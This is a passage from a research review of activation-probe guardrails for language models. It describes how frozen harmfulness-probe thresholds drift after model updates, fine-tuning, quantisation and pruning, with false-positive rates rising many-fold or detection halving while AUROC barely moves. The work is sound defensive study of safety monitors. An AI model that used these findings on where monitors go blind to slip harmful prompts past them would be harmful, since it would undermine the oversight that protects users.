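| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | WildGuardMix | 5.87 (4.92–7.12) | closed | 3.70 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.003 |
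| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 1.05 (1.00–1.10) | within | 1.01 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 1.06 (1.03–1.09) | within | 1.05 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.000 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 0.78 (0.71–0.86) | within | 0.63 | 82.5% → 77.8% | −0.001 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 0.91 (0.87–0.94) | within | 0.90 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.000 |

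Detection rose in all ten tests that failed closed, so the update caused more false alarms in those tests but not more missed harmful prompts. AUROC also rose slightly in six of the ten, so a team that checked only AUROC would have recorded an improvement. None of the 18 probes is stale under the AUROC-based staleness rule, whose criteria come from Duan's benchmark.

Four of the ten are borderline because the range of their ratio includes 2. These are both tests of Llama-3's chat update, the Llama-3.1 chat update, and the step from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 among chat models. The results for Mistral, Gemma-2 and the first OLMo-2 step are much clearer, with ranges that begin above 4.

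A "within" result describes only false positives. When Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2, the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold hardly changed, but detection fell by almost five percentage points. Scoring benign prompts on Qwen2.5 would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Tulu 3 lost about as much detection in its DPO step, and its false positives fell too little to count as failing open.

Other layers often did worse than the selected one. Across the layers that Shire and Kim tried in the first phase, the largest false-positive ratio in each test ranged from 3.27 to 53.92. AUROC also fell further at some of these layers, by up to 0.11, but larger falls did not reliably accompany higher false-positive ratios. Over 156 combinations of test and layer, the rank correlation between the two was 0.37 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.67).

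Shire and Kim also found the effect when they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that has one hidden layer and reads the same activations. In the first phase, the network's false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of nine tests, compared with eight for the linear probe. The network's AUROC changed by at most 0.0079.

### Two Mistral updates with opposite results

On Aegis 2.0, the frozen threshold flagged 1.01% of benign prompts on Mistral's base model and 15.12% on the chat version, while AUROC fell from 0.9170 to 0.9112. In the earlier example of 9,900 benign and 100 harmful prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 100 to about 1,500. The probe would catch 79 harmful prompts instead of 40, but only one flagged prompt in 20 would be harmful, down from more than one in four.

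Dividing 15.12 by 1.01 gives about 15, but the table has 17.38 because it averages the ratios from individual reassignments, and the ratio is very large when the old rate happened to be low. Shire and Kim also computed a geometric mean, which is less affected by very large ratios, and got 16.35. By either measure, the increase is far larger than chance variation in the threshold could cause.

Detection rose because the chat model's scores moved up, not because the probe improved. The old threshold now sits lower in the score distribution, so the probe flags more prompts, both harmful and harmless. With the threshold reset to allow only 1% false positives, the same probe catches slightly fewer harmful prompts than before, as the previous section described.

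Mistral's next chat release had the opposite effect. When version 0.2 replaced version 0.1, the detection rate on WildGuardMix fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.9776 to 0.9733. The false positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of what it had been. With the same daily traffic, the probe would miss about 64 harmful prompts instead of 26 and raise about 42 flags in total instead of 173.

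AUROC fell by 0.0058 in one case and 0.0043 in the other. Drops this small give no sign that one guardrail is sending its reviewers far too many prompts and the other now misses most harmful ones.

The cause of the lower scores in version 0.2 is unknown. Both versions receive the same prompt in the same wrapping, so a change of format is not the reason. Besides the weights, the release changed a constant in the encoding of word positions and a limit that had let each token attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens. Mistral's base model had the same two changes between versions 0.1 and 0.2, and its false-positive ratio at the selected layer was 1.01. The settings alone therefore seem unlikely to be the cause, although Shire and Kim tested the base models with a different dataset and with bare text.

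### A looser target of 5%

Some teams can tolerate more false alarms, so Shire and Kim repeated the analysis with thresholds set to flag 5% of benign prompts. Five tests still fail closed: both Mistral chat updates, Gemma-2, OLMo-2's chat update and OLMo-2's first training step. The Mistral v0.2 release still fails open, and the other 12 tests stay within a factor of two.

Another five tests fail closed at the 1% target but stay within the limit at the 5% target. They were moderate failures, with ratios between 2.08 and 3.22 at 1%, and their ratios fell below the cut-off at 5%, to between 1.56 and 1.83. Smaller ratios are likely at 5% because the tail is less steep there.

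A smaller ratio can add more false alarms when the target rate is higher. For Llama-3.1's chat update, a ratio of 2.15 at the 1% target adds about 114 false alarms a day to the example traffic, while a ratio of 1.83 at the 5% target adds more than 400. Under the factor-of-two rule, the guardrail fails closed only at the 1% target.

Shire and Kim also ran a stricter test that allows for noise. A threshold set on 1,000 prompts misses its target somewhat even on the old model, so they counted damage only when the updated model missed by clearly more. Among the seven first-phase updates on Aegis 2.0, they found damage in two at the 1% target (Mistral and Gemma-2) and in six at the 5% target (all but Qwen2.5). This reverses the result of the other test, where the 5% target looked better.

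This is partly because the noise at 5% has less than half the spread it has at 1%. Smaller noise is not the full explanation, because for Llama-3.1 the average miss in excess of the noise also grew slightly, even though the ratio fell. Shire and Kim say they do not know why the two tests disagree. They advise measuring at the target the guardrail actually uses.

### Safe prompts that sound harmful

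An average over all benign prompts can hide a probe's errors on particular kinds of prompt. XSTest, originally built to find chat models that refuse too much, contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. Shire and Kim used it to see which prompts the frozen probe flags, keeping the thresholds they had set on Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix.

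Mistral's chat update again had the largest effect in the first phase. At the selected layer, the probe flagged safe XSTest prompts 13.5 times as often as before. At layer 16, the share of safe prompts flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0%, and the share of unsafe prompts flagged rose from 41.7% to 90.1%. Flagging of safe prompts rose by a factor of 6.15 for Gemma-2, 2.72 for the step from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, and between 1.25 and 2.03 for the other three chat updates.

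The second phase shows how far these prompts can diverge from ordinary benign ones.

| Update | Ratio, ordinary benign prompts | Ratio, safe XSTest prompts | Unsafe XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 47.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.25 | 5.20 | 58.3% → 81.8% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 2.42 | 53.8% → 56.9% |
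| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 2.18 | 55.0% → 58.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.87 | 10.40 | 46.2% → 96.1% |

For Qwen and Phi, the share of ordinary benign prompts flagged stayed close to its target, but the probe flagged more than twice as many safe prompts that sound harmful as it did before the update. The share of unsafe prompts flagged rose by only three or four percentage points. A check on general traffic would have missed this change, but people who write about weapons, drugs or crime for ordinary reasons would have noticed it. Qwen's default system text changed along with its weights, so the weight update may not fully explain Qwen's result. Phi's input did not change.

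The four later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu 3 had little effect on results for safe XSTest prompts, with ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. All of these figures come from only 250 prompts, so they are less precise than those for ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim made no predictions about them in advance.

### Do the mean and the spread explain the change?

If an update only shifts and stretches the scores, two numbers should be enough to work out the new false-positive rate: the mean of the benign scores and their standard deviation. Shire and Kim call this the two-moment model. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation on the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ those on the updated model. The two-moment model takes each benign prompt's old score s and replaces it with

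μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

It then compares the fraction of these values that reach the frozen threshold with the real false-positive rate on the updated model, using no harmful prompts at any step.

Suppose the old benign scores are normally distributed with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is −0.35, which flags 1% of them. After an update, the mean is −4 and the standard deviation is 2.2. Solving the formula for s shows that every prompt with an old score of at least −1.68 should now reach the threshold, which is 4.9% of the benign prompts. Ignoring the change in spread would give a prediction of only 3.4%. Shire and Kim count the actual old scores instead of assuming a normal distribution, so their calculation preserves the tail's original shape.

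The spread matters because stretching the scores moves prompts in the tail much further than those near the middle. If the scores are normally distributed, a 13% increase in the standard deviation doubles the false-positive rate even when the mean doesn't change, and a 10% decrease halves it.

For the second phase, Shire and Kim registered their predictions before they had any evaluation scores. They applied the two-moment model to the nine updates at seven layers each and predicted that it would come within a factor of 1.5 of the true ratio in at least 80% of the 63 combinations. It came that close in 90.5% of them, compared with 73.0% for a simpler version that uses the shift in the mean but ignores the spread.

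But much of that success came from easy cases. In 41 of the 63 combinations, the false-positive rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of "no change" would have been right 65% of the time. The other 22 combinations, where the rate changed more, are harder to forecast.

| | Combinations | Two-moment model within a factor of 1.5 | Shift of the mean alone within a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
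| First phase, rate moved | 120 | 103 (86%) | 32 (27%) |
| Second phase, all | 63 | 57 (90.5%) | 46 (73%) |
| Second phase, rate moved | 22 | 17 (77%) | 9 (41%) |

The two-moment model is right in 17 of these 22 combinations, just below the 80% criterion that Shire and Kim had set for the whole group. They identified the combinations that moved only after seeing the scores, so this breakdown is not a registered result. It is still more informative than the whole-group figure, and it shows that including the spread helps, since the mean alone is right in fewer than half of the combinations in either phase.

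The two-moment model can explain a change in the false-positive rate but cannot forecast it, because it needs the benign prompts' scores on the updated model. Anyone with those scores could count the false positives directly. Shire and Kim took the mean and spread from the same prompts whose false-positive rate they wanted to explain. A good fit means that most of the failure is a shift and stretch of the scores, which a new threshold can undo. Shire and Kim later used the idea in a check that takes the mean and spread from one set of benign prompts and tests the estimate on another.

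Shire and Kim also used labels to fit new probes on the updated models, with a weaker penalty than in the main tests. This improved AUROC by a median of only 0.002 across 16 sets of layers, so the old probe's direction still separated harmful from benign prompts almost as well as a new one.

### How much the tests can establish

Eight of nine thresholds failed closed in the first phase, when base models were turned into chat models, compared with two of nine in the second, when chat models were updated. The prompt format and the method of selecting updates also changed between phases, so the design cannot show whether the kind of update caused the difference. Shire and Kim chose the second phase's updates by a rule they had registered in advance, but no surviving written rule explains the choice in the first.

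Some of the movement may come from the prompt format. In the first phase, the chat models read bare text without their usual template, which is unfamiliar input for them, and few teams would run them that way. The step from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B avoids this problem because both are base models, which normally read bare text. The false-positive rate still rose more than threefold in that step, although the update also changed how the model encodes word positions.

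In the second phase, the input changed in both tests that failed closed. Llama-3.1's chat version adds a block of system text, and OLMo-2 goes from bare text to a chat template. Of the six updates in this phase that did not change the input, none failed closed and one failed open. A deployer gets the new weights and the new input format together, so their combined effect is what matters in practice. However, these results cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the format.

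How the probe reads the prompt matters even more. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that, much like Duan's, use the activation at the last position of the templated prompt instead of an average over the user's message. The results for the three updates that change the input came out differently:

- The Llama chat update went from 2.25 times as many false positives to 0.50 times as many, which now counts as failing open.
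- The Qwen update went from 1.03 to 0.24, which also fails open.
- OLMo-2's first step went from 5.87 to 0.53, just inside the limit, and its AUROC fell by 0.048, close to the 0.05 at which the staleness rule would react.

Mistral v0.2 failed open with both token-averaged and last-position probes. With last-position probes, three of the nine second-phase updates failed open and none failed closed. The Llama update raised the number of safe XSTest prompts flagged about fivefold with token-averaged probes but halved it with last-position probes. Shire and Kim selected the layer and penalty afresh for the last-position probes, so the position of the reading may not be the only cause. Even so, most failures in the main results may raise false positives because those probes average over tokens, and a probe built differently may not fail in the same direction.

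The single fail-open case in the main results is weak evidence about how often updates cause missed detections. Shire and Kim say it shows neither a tendency to fail open nor that such failures are rare. The 18 tests are not independent, since some share a starting model (Llama-3-8B, for example, is used in three). The probes come from two safety datasets, and all the models have open weights and at most nine billion parameters, so the much larger models behind commercial products remain untested.

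Shire and Kim recorded their predictions as dated commits in their own private repository, not in a public registry. Outsiders can get the server's log of those commits only on request, but Shire and Kim have released the code, the list of predictions and the result records. Of 107 predictions, 69 held and 24 failed, while the rest were unsupported, refuted, withdrawn or undecided. To their credit, they reported all 24 failures, and by their own count they had predicted a larger effect than the data showed in at least 16 of them.

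The headline counts are not among the registered results. Shire and Kim chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores of phase one, and sorted the tests into "closed", "open" and "within" after all the scores existed. The choice of cut-offs affects the close calls in the table but hardly matters for the large effects, since a ratio of 17 or 0.06 is a failure by any sensible cut-off.

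Differences between graphics processors are unlikely to explain these results. Four of the tests, including the one with Mistral's 17-fold rise, lack complete records of which processors the researchers used before and after the update. But when they ran the same Mistral base model on two types of processor, the false-positive rate changed by at most 0.3%.

### Two submissions under review

Two anonymous submissions from October 2026 cover the same problem in other models. The descriptions here rely on the summaries of both in Shire and Kim's paper.

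*The base case*, under review for computational linguistics conferences, tests safety probes on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model. The researchers trained probes on the base model and on later training checkpoints, then applied each one, without retraining, to the other checkpoints and to fine-tuned versions of the final model. They set each threshold for 5% false positives on the model where they had trained the probe. Rankings held but the thresholds drifted, as in Shire and Kim's results on a different set of models. Shire and Kim do not report the size of the drift or whether it raised or lowered false positives, so the submission cannot help decide which direction is more common.

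The submission reports that updates to a model that has already had post-training (the instruction and preference training that follows the base model) move the threshold less than updates to the base model. OLMo-2 shows the same pattern in Shire and Kim's table, with a large jump at the first training step and almost none at the next two, but the format also changed at that first step. The pattern does not always hold, since the probe lost half of its detections on Mistral's v0.2 chat release, where the starting model was already a chat model.

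*Rankings survive, scales drift*, under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, is about probes that predict when a vision-language model (one that processes images as well as text) will make an error. It reports that post-training mostly adds the same amount to all scores, so the ranking survives but the probe's probabilities no longer match how often errors occur.

This result may be compatible with Shire and Kim's finding that a shift alone explains only 27% of the first-phase changes that moved the false-positive rate, because the two concern different quantities. Calibration error averages over all inputs, most of which lie far from the extreme tail, so the shift can account for most of it. The false-positive rate at a 1% threshold, however, depends on that tail, where a modest change in spread has a large effect. The models and tasks also differ, and Shire and Kim's summary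 gives no figures that would allow a direct comparison.

The same submission also proves that no correction using only the unlabelled scores can restore probability calibration after every possible update. For example, an error probe's scores may rise after an update because the scale has drifted or because the updated model makes more errors, and the scores can look identical in both cases. A false-positive rate is easier to restore, because it depends only on benign prompts, which a team can store and score again.

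## Which fine-tunes move the scores in controlled experiments

When a developer releases a new model version, the training data, the length of training and often the prompt format change at once, so comparing releases doesn't reveal which kind of training makes a probe less reliable. In a controlled experiment, researchers fine-tune a model on data they choose and score the same prompts before and after. The largest such experiment is Duan's benchmark from June 2026, which measures how well probes rank prompts. Shire and Kim ran a smaller one that measures the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold. In both, safety training disturbed a harmfulness probe more than training on another subject did. But Duan found that many probes ranked prompts much worse after fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim found almost no loss of ranking.

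### Twelve updates to two models

Duan used two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained four kinds of probe on each:

- The harmfulness probe separates harmful from benign WildGuardMix prompts.
- The privacy probe separates texts that contain personal information from texts that don't.
- The high-stakes probe separates synthetic prompts about serious situations from matched prompts about trivial ones.
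- The refusal-compliance probe separates the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones that resemble them. Despite its name, it classifies the prompt and not the model's decision to refuse.

Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantisation. Three are LoRA adapters trained on general instructions, refusals, and rewriting texts to remove personal information. Three more are the same adapters merged into the model's weights, and the last is a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data. Duan read the activations at six layers and trained five probes at each layer on overlapping random samples. The design had 2,880 cells, one for each combination of model, probe type, update, layer and sample. Duan completed 2,520 of them. The other 360 needed quantised versions of Gemma that nobody had published.

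| Update | Cells | Median AUROC change | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
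| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Sampling noise cannot explain the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning. Each probe was tested on at most 300 prompts, so its AUROC is uncertain by about 0.01 or 0.02. But the quantised models were tested on the same prompts, and AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 16 of their 840 cells.

The number of cells overstates the amount of independent evidence. Merging an adapter changes almost nothing, so the merged models repeat the LoRA results. Without them, the fine-tuning figures come from four training runs on each model. Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median AUROC change varied by at most 0.024 between them, so a single unlucky run does not explain the result.

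Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging update, but the comparison with LoRA also varies the training data. The QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over general, safety and privacy training. QLoRA's higher share could therefore come from the safety data instead of the quantised base model.

The quantisation figures also cover only ranking. Quantisation can shift every score, as Varshney points out, so a probe that looks unaffected in this table may still need a new threshold.

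### Privacy probes lost the most

The damage varied widely between the four kinds of probe.

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median AUROC change | Fell by 0.05 or more, all cells | Fell by 0.05 or more, fine-tuned models only | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 82–86% | −0.067 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 50–54% | −0.100 |
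| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 28–31% | −0.117 |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8–12% | −0.033 |

Duan reports the shares for all cells, a third of which belong to quantised models. The column for fine-tuned models follows from those counts. For example, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 226 of the 630 harmfulness cells. At most 16 of these drops can have come from quantisation, so AUROC fell that far in at least 210 of the 420 cells for fine-tuned models, or half of them.

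Duan offers two explanations for the privacy result. The first is that personal information is a narrow surface feature, which the model may encode in directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. The second is that some of the adapters trained the model to handle personal information differently. The second cannot fully explain the result, because in a smaller test with three updates, the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC under every update. The harmfulness probes lost AUROC mainly under safety training, and only 0.017 under privacy training.

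The refusal-compliance probes changed little even when the adapter trained the model to refuse. Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily make its probe stale. The evidence for this is weak, because the probe detects whether a prompt is unsafe, and refusal training doesn't change which prompts are unsafe.

Fine-tuning rarely erased the information the probes used. In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. If a probe had dropped from 0.95 to 0.85, a typical refit probe would reach about 0.948. The updated model still separates the two kinds of prompt, but along a different direction from the one the frozen probe uses. Unlike the failures in released updates, this kind of loss can't be fixed with a new threshold alone and requires new probe weights or corrected activations.

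### Did Duan re-set the threshold?

For harmfulness probes, median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.10. If Duan kept the old threshold, a shift in all the scores could explain the drop in recall. If Duan set a new threshold for each updated model, the drop means the probe separates harmful from benign prompts less well at the low false-positive rates where guardrails operate.

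Duan does not state whether the threshold was frozen or set anew for each model, but the name of the measure implies a new threshold for each. Shire and Kim also note that Duan gives no false-positive rate for a frozen threshold.

The sizes of the two drops fit this reading. If harmful and benign scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.946 corresponds to 47.7% recall at 1% false positives, and an AUROC of 0.922 corresponds to 37.3%. The predicted loss is therefore about 10 percentage points, which matches what Duan reports. At 5% false positives, the predicted loss is 9.4 points, and Duan reports 8.7. This match doesn't prove the reading, because real scores are not exactly normal and each median may come from a different cell.

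Assuming that Duan did re-set the threshold, this simplest fix did not recover the lost recall. An AUROC-based staleness rule would miss much of the loss. A fall of 0.024 is less than half the drop that triggers the rule, but the probe in the example loses more than a fifth of its detections.

The figure also doesn't measure how a frozen threshold would have performed on these models. If the update in the example also added one standard deviation to every score, the old threshold would catch 75% of harmful prompts and flag 9.2% of benign ones. If the update subtracted one standard deviation instead, the old threshold would catch only 9% of harmful prompts. Recall at a reset threshold would be 37.3% in both cases.

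These recall figures are also coarse. A test set of 300 prompts has about 150 benign ones, so one or two benign scores determine the 1% threshold. Taking the median over many cells helps less than it would if the cells were independent, because the cells for each kind of probe reuse the same test prompts.

### General and safety data compared

Shire and Kim measured the frozen threshold directly. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the base model Mistral-7B v0.1, using a general dataset, Alpaca, and two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless. HH-harmless contains conversations from Anthropic in which people try to get harmful answers from an assistant. For each dataset, they trained for 25, 100 and 400 steps, then applied frozen probes for Aegis 2.0 with a 1% threshold.

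They summarise the damage with a number they call the frozen error. At each layer, they divide the false-positive rate after the update by the 1% target and take the absolute value of the natural logarithm, then average the results over all layers. An error of 0 means that every layer is exactly on target. The typical factor in the table is the exponential of the frozen error, so an error of 0.69 corresponds to a factor of two. The last three columns are for layer 12, the layer selected for the probe, and give the change in the share of harmful prompts caught, the length of the average shift in benign activations, and the cosine between that shift and the probe's direction.

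| Training data | Steps | Frozen error | Typical factor | Change in detection | Length of shift | Cosine with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 0.45 | 1.6 | +3.9 points | 28.9 | −0.001 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 0.31 | 1.4 | +3.4 points | 17.5 | −0.001 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 0.38 | 1.5 | +2.9 points | 16.1 | −0.003 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 2.61 | 13.6 | +37.5 points | 59.0 | 0.059 |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 1.90 | 6.7 | +22.0 points | 27.2 | 0.049 |
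| HH-harmless | 400 | 1.82 | 6.1 | +21.3 points | 23.3 | 0.057 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 2.34 | 10.4 | +27.4 points | 51.2 | 0.041 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 1.53 | 4.6 | +10.5 points | 22.3 | 0.035 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 1.59–2.06 | 4.9–7.8 | +19.0 points | 25.1 | 0.046 |

(For PKU-SafeRLHF at 400 steps, the table gives the 95% range over random splits of the benign prompts.)

After the same number of steps, the frozen error was 5 to 7 times as large for the safety datasets as for Alpaca. This is a ratio of logarithms, not of false-positive rates. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate was typically off target by a factor of 1.6 for Alpaca and 10 to 14 for the safety datasets. At the worst layer, it reached 1.6 times its target for Alpaca, 21 times for PKU-SafeRLHF and 34 times for HH-harmless.

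The ratio of 5 to 7 is also imprecise, because Alpaca's errors are close to what chance would produce. Even with no update, a threshold set on 1,000 benign prompts and tested on 2,000 others would give an error of roughly 0.3. The 95% ranges for the ratio run from about 2 to 12. A safer conclusion is that safety training moved the threshold a long way and general training barely moved it.

Detection rose in all nine runs, so none of these fine-tunes made the frozen threshold miss more harmful prompts at the selected layer. The safety fine-tunes pushed benign prompts over the threshold. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, but they don't claim to have shown the cause.

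#### Shorter training did more damage

The frozen error was largest after 25 steps for every dataset, although Shire and Kim had predicted that the damage would grow, or at least not shrink, with more training. The activations had also moved furthest after 25 steps. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the length of the shift was 51.2 after 25 steps and 22.3 after 100. Nobody has explained this pattern, but it means that a team cannot assume a brief fine-tune will leave its threshold intact.

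#### A shift almost perpendicular to the probe

The near-perpendicular shift described earlier for PKU-SafeRLHF after 25 steps appears in all six safety runs, at angles between 86.6 and 88 degrees. Most of the cosines were still larger than expected by chance, since 97.5% of random directions have an absolute cosine below about 0.035.

Benign prompts moved a distance of 3.5 along the probe's direction (shift length times cosine) after 25 steps on HH-harmless, 2.1 after 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, and between 0.8 and 1.3 in the other four safety runs. The six safety runs rank in the same order by this distance as by the rise in detection. The length of the shift alone is a worse predictor. After 25 steps, Alpaca had shifted activations further than either safety dataset had after 100 steps, but it changed detection by only four points.

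#### Contaminated data and single runs

The HH-harmless results have a flaw because some evaluation items were also in the training data. Shire and Kim removed training conversations whose opening prompt was in the evaluation data, but they did not check the user's later turns. After 400 steps, the model had trained on 810 conversations that contained 763 evaluation items, including 7.9% of the benign Aegis prompts. Shorter runs had less overlap, with 55 items after 25 steps. When Shire and Kim removed 826 matching items from the evaluation, HH-harmless still did more damage than Alpaca at every length of training.

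They found no such exact overlap for PKU-SafeRLHF or Alpaca, so comparing those two gives cleaner evidence. They could not rule out paraphrased evaluation prompts in any of the datasets.

Each combination of dataset and length also had only one training run, so the ranges that Shire and Kim report reflect the choice of benign prompts, not variation between training runs. Duan's three safety adapters gave similar AUROCs, but a threshold at 1% is more sensitive than AUROC.

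Three datasets are also too few to show which property of safety data moves the scores. PKU-SafeRLHF differs from Alpaca in both its questions and its answers, so the probe's scores might move because the model learns to refuse, because it trains on many prompts about harmful subjects, or both. An experiment that kept the same harmful questions and varied the answers could separate these two causes.

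### Why the two studies disagree about ranking

Under the staleness rule built from Duan's criteria, none of the nine LoRA runs made Shire and Kim's probe stale at its selected layer. The median AUROC change was about −0.009, a quarter of Duan's −0.037 for LoRA. The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Duan | Shire and Kim's LoRA runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, chat versions | Mistral-7B v0.1, base version |
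| Layer | Six fixed layers, all counted | The layer with the best AUROC on the old model |
| Activation used | Final token of the prompt | Average over all tokens |
| Training prompts per probe | At most 595 | 3,200 |
| Task | Four tasks | Harmfulness only |
| Penalty on large weights | Not stated | Strong, chosen on held-out prompts |
| Unit judged stale | Each single probe | Average of five probes |

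The choice of tasks explains only a little of the difference between Duan's results and Shire and Kim's. Privacy accounts for 360 of Duan's 768 large drops, and Shire and Kim did not test privacy probes. But at least half of Duan's harmfulness cells on fine-tuned models also fell by 0.05 or more, and those probes used WildGuardMix, one of Shire and Kim's two datasets.

Layer choice cannot account for most of the gap, even though Duan counts layers that nobody would have picked for a deployed probe. When Shire and Kim applied the rule to every layer they tried in their first phase of released updates, it flagged only 2 of 156 combinations. In the LoRA runs, it flagged only about 4% of the combinations in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

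Reading only the final token probably matters more. Averaging over many tokens smooths out changes that differ between positions, while a final-token probe depends on one vector. The OLMo-2 result described earlier fits this explanation. Switching to the last position turned a slight rise in AUROC into a fall of 0.048, although that test also changed the layer and penalty.

The effect of having few training prompts depends on the penalty. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates per activation, so a probe trained on 595 prompts can separate them perfectly in many ways. With a weak penalty, it may put large weights on coordinates that separate the training prompts only by chance. An update that disturbs those coordinates changes the scores by different amounts for different prompts, which damages the ranking. Shire and Kim's probes also had fewer prompts than coordinates, but a strong penalty kept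 their weights small. When they weakened the penalty to the default of a common software library, the largest AUROC drop at any layer, across the first phase and one extra update, grew from 0.106 to 0.157.

A probe trained on few prompts can still be stable. Duan's refusal-compliance probes had the fewest training prompts, about 270 each, and were the most stable.

Judging each probe separately also produces a few more stale results. In the 25-step HH-harmless run, the average AUROC of the five probes never fell by as much as 0.05, but one probe's AUROC fell by 0.055. Such borderline cases are far too rare to explain a 43% share.

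No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. Shire and Kim say they cannot separate the effects of model, data, task and amount of training using their records, and they call the difference unexplained. The token position and the penalty seem most likely to explain it, and both would be easy to test with Duan's adapters.

### Similar probes, different losses

A third experiment makes the disagreement harder to resolve. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) followed Duan's design with XSTest and the same six layers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 refusal examples. Of the two, only the 7B model also appears in Duan's benchmark.

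Bakker and Louizos's ordinary linear probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points of AUROC (on a scale where 100 is perfect) on the 3B model and 4.8 to 8.1 points on the 7B model. Duan's probes hardly changed on XSTest. Part of the contrast may come from how each paper summarises its results. Bakker and Louizos report averages over layers, and one or two layers with large losses can pull an average down while the median change stays near zero. The fine-tuning data also differ.

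QLoRA was not consistently worse than LoRA. On the 7B model, probes lost 4.8 points under QLoRA and 8.1 under LoRA with 256 training examples. With 512 examples, they lost 5.8 under QLoRA and 5.1 under LoRA. Which method was worse also varied on the 3B model. Both methods used the same training data here, so the results count against Duan's suggestion that adapting a quantised model is especially harmful.

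Quantisation alone changed AUROC by 0.3 points or less on the 7B model. On the 3B model, it lowered AUROC by 2.3 points at eight bits and 3.6 at four bits, mostly at one layer.

Bakker and Louizos also tested a probe that takes angles as input instead of raw activation coordinates. They chose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and measured the angles between each new prompt's activation vector and those of the anchors. An angle does not change when an activation becomes longer or shorter, so uniform changes in norm do not affect the probe, but adding the same vector to every activation can.

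The main version joins the activations from six layers into one vector before computing the angles. After fine-tuning, these probes lost 3.3 to 4.2 points on the 3B model and 0.1 to 1.2 on the 7B model, much less than ordinary probes. A version that used one layer at a time lost up to 13 points on the 7B model, more than the ordinary probes did. The improvement may therefore come largely from combining layers. Testing an ordinary probe that reads all six layers would have settled the question, but the comparison does not include one.

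Recomputing the anchors' activations on the updated model did not reliably help. In several tests with 512 examples, it lowered the main version's AUROC by up to 2.9 points.

Anchors also let a probe trained on one model work on an unrelated one. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activation vectors of the same length, but an ordinary probe trained on one performed at chance on the other in the main tests. A frozen probe works after an update only because the new model inherits most of the old one's internal coordinates.

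Bakker and Louizos measured the effect of fine-tuning only by AUROC. An anchored probe may keep its ranking of examples and still need a new threshold. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Pruning, simulated drift and an image-classifier parallel

Some forms of compression do change how often a probe flags prompts at a fixed threshold. *Frozen input-harm probes under compression* (2026), an anonymous submission to ICLR 2027, tested 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. According to Shire and Kim's summary, pruning lowered both the probe's flag rate at a fixed threshold and the share of harmful prompts it caught. The LoRA runs failed in the opposite direction. The submission also warns that a probe's AUROC can hold up even when the compressed model no longer refuses harmful requests. In that case, the probe can still distinguish harmful prompts, but a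 team could not rely on the model's refusals as a backup.

Simulated disturbances can do far more damage than any of these updates. In *I can't believe it's not robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) disturbed the embeddings (vectors that represent a text) that a toxicity classifier reads. Shire and Kim report that the classifier's AUROC fell to chance while its confidence stayed high. Shifting all inputs equally could not lower a linear classifier's AUROC, so the disturbance must move different inputs by different amounts.

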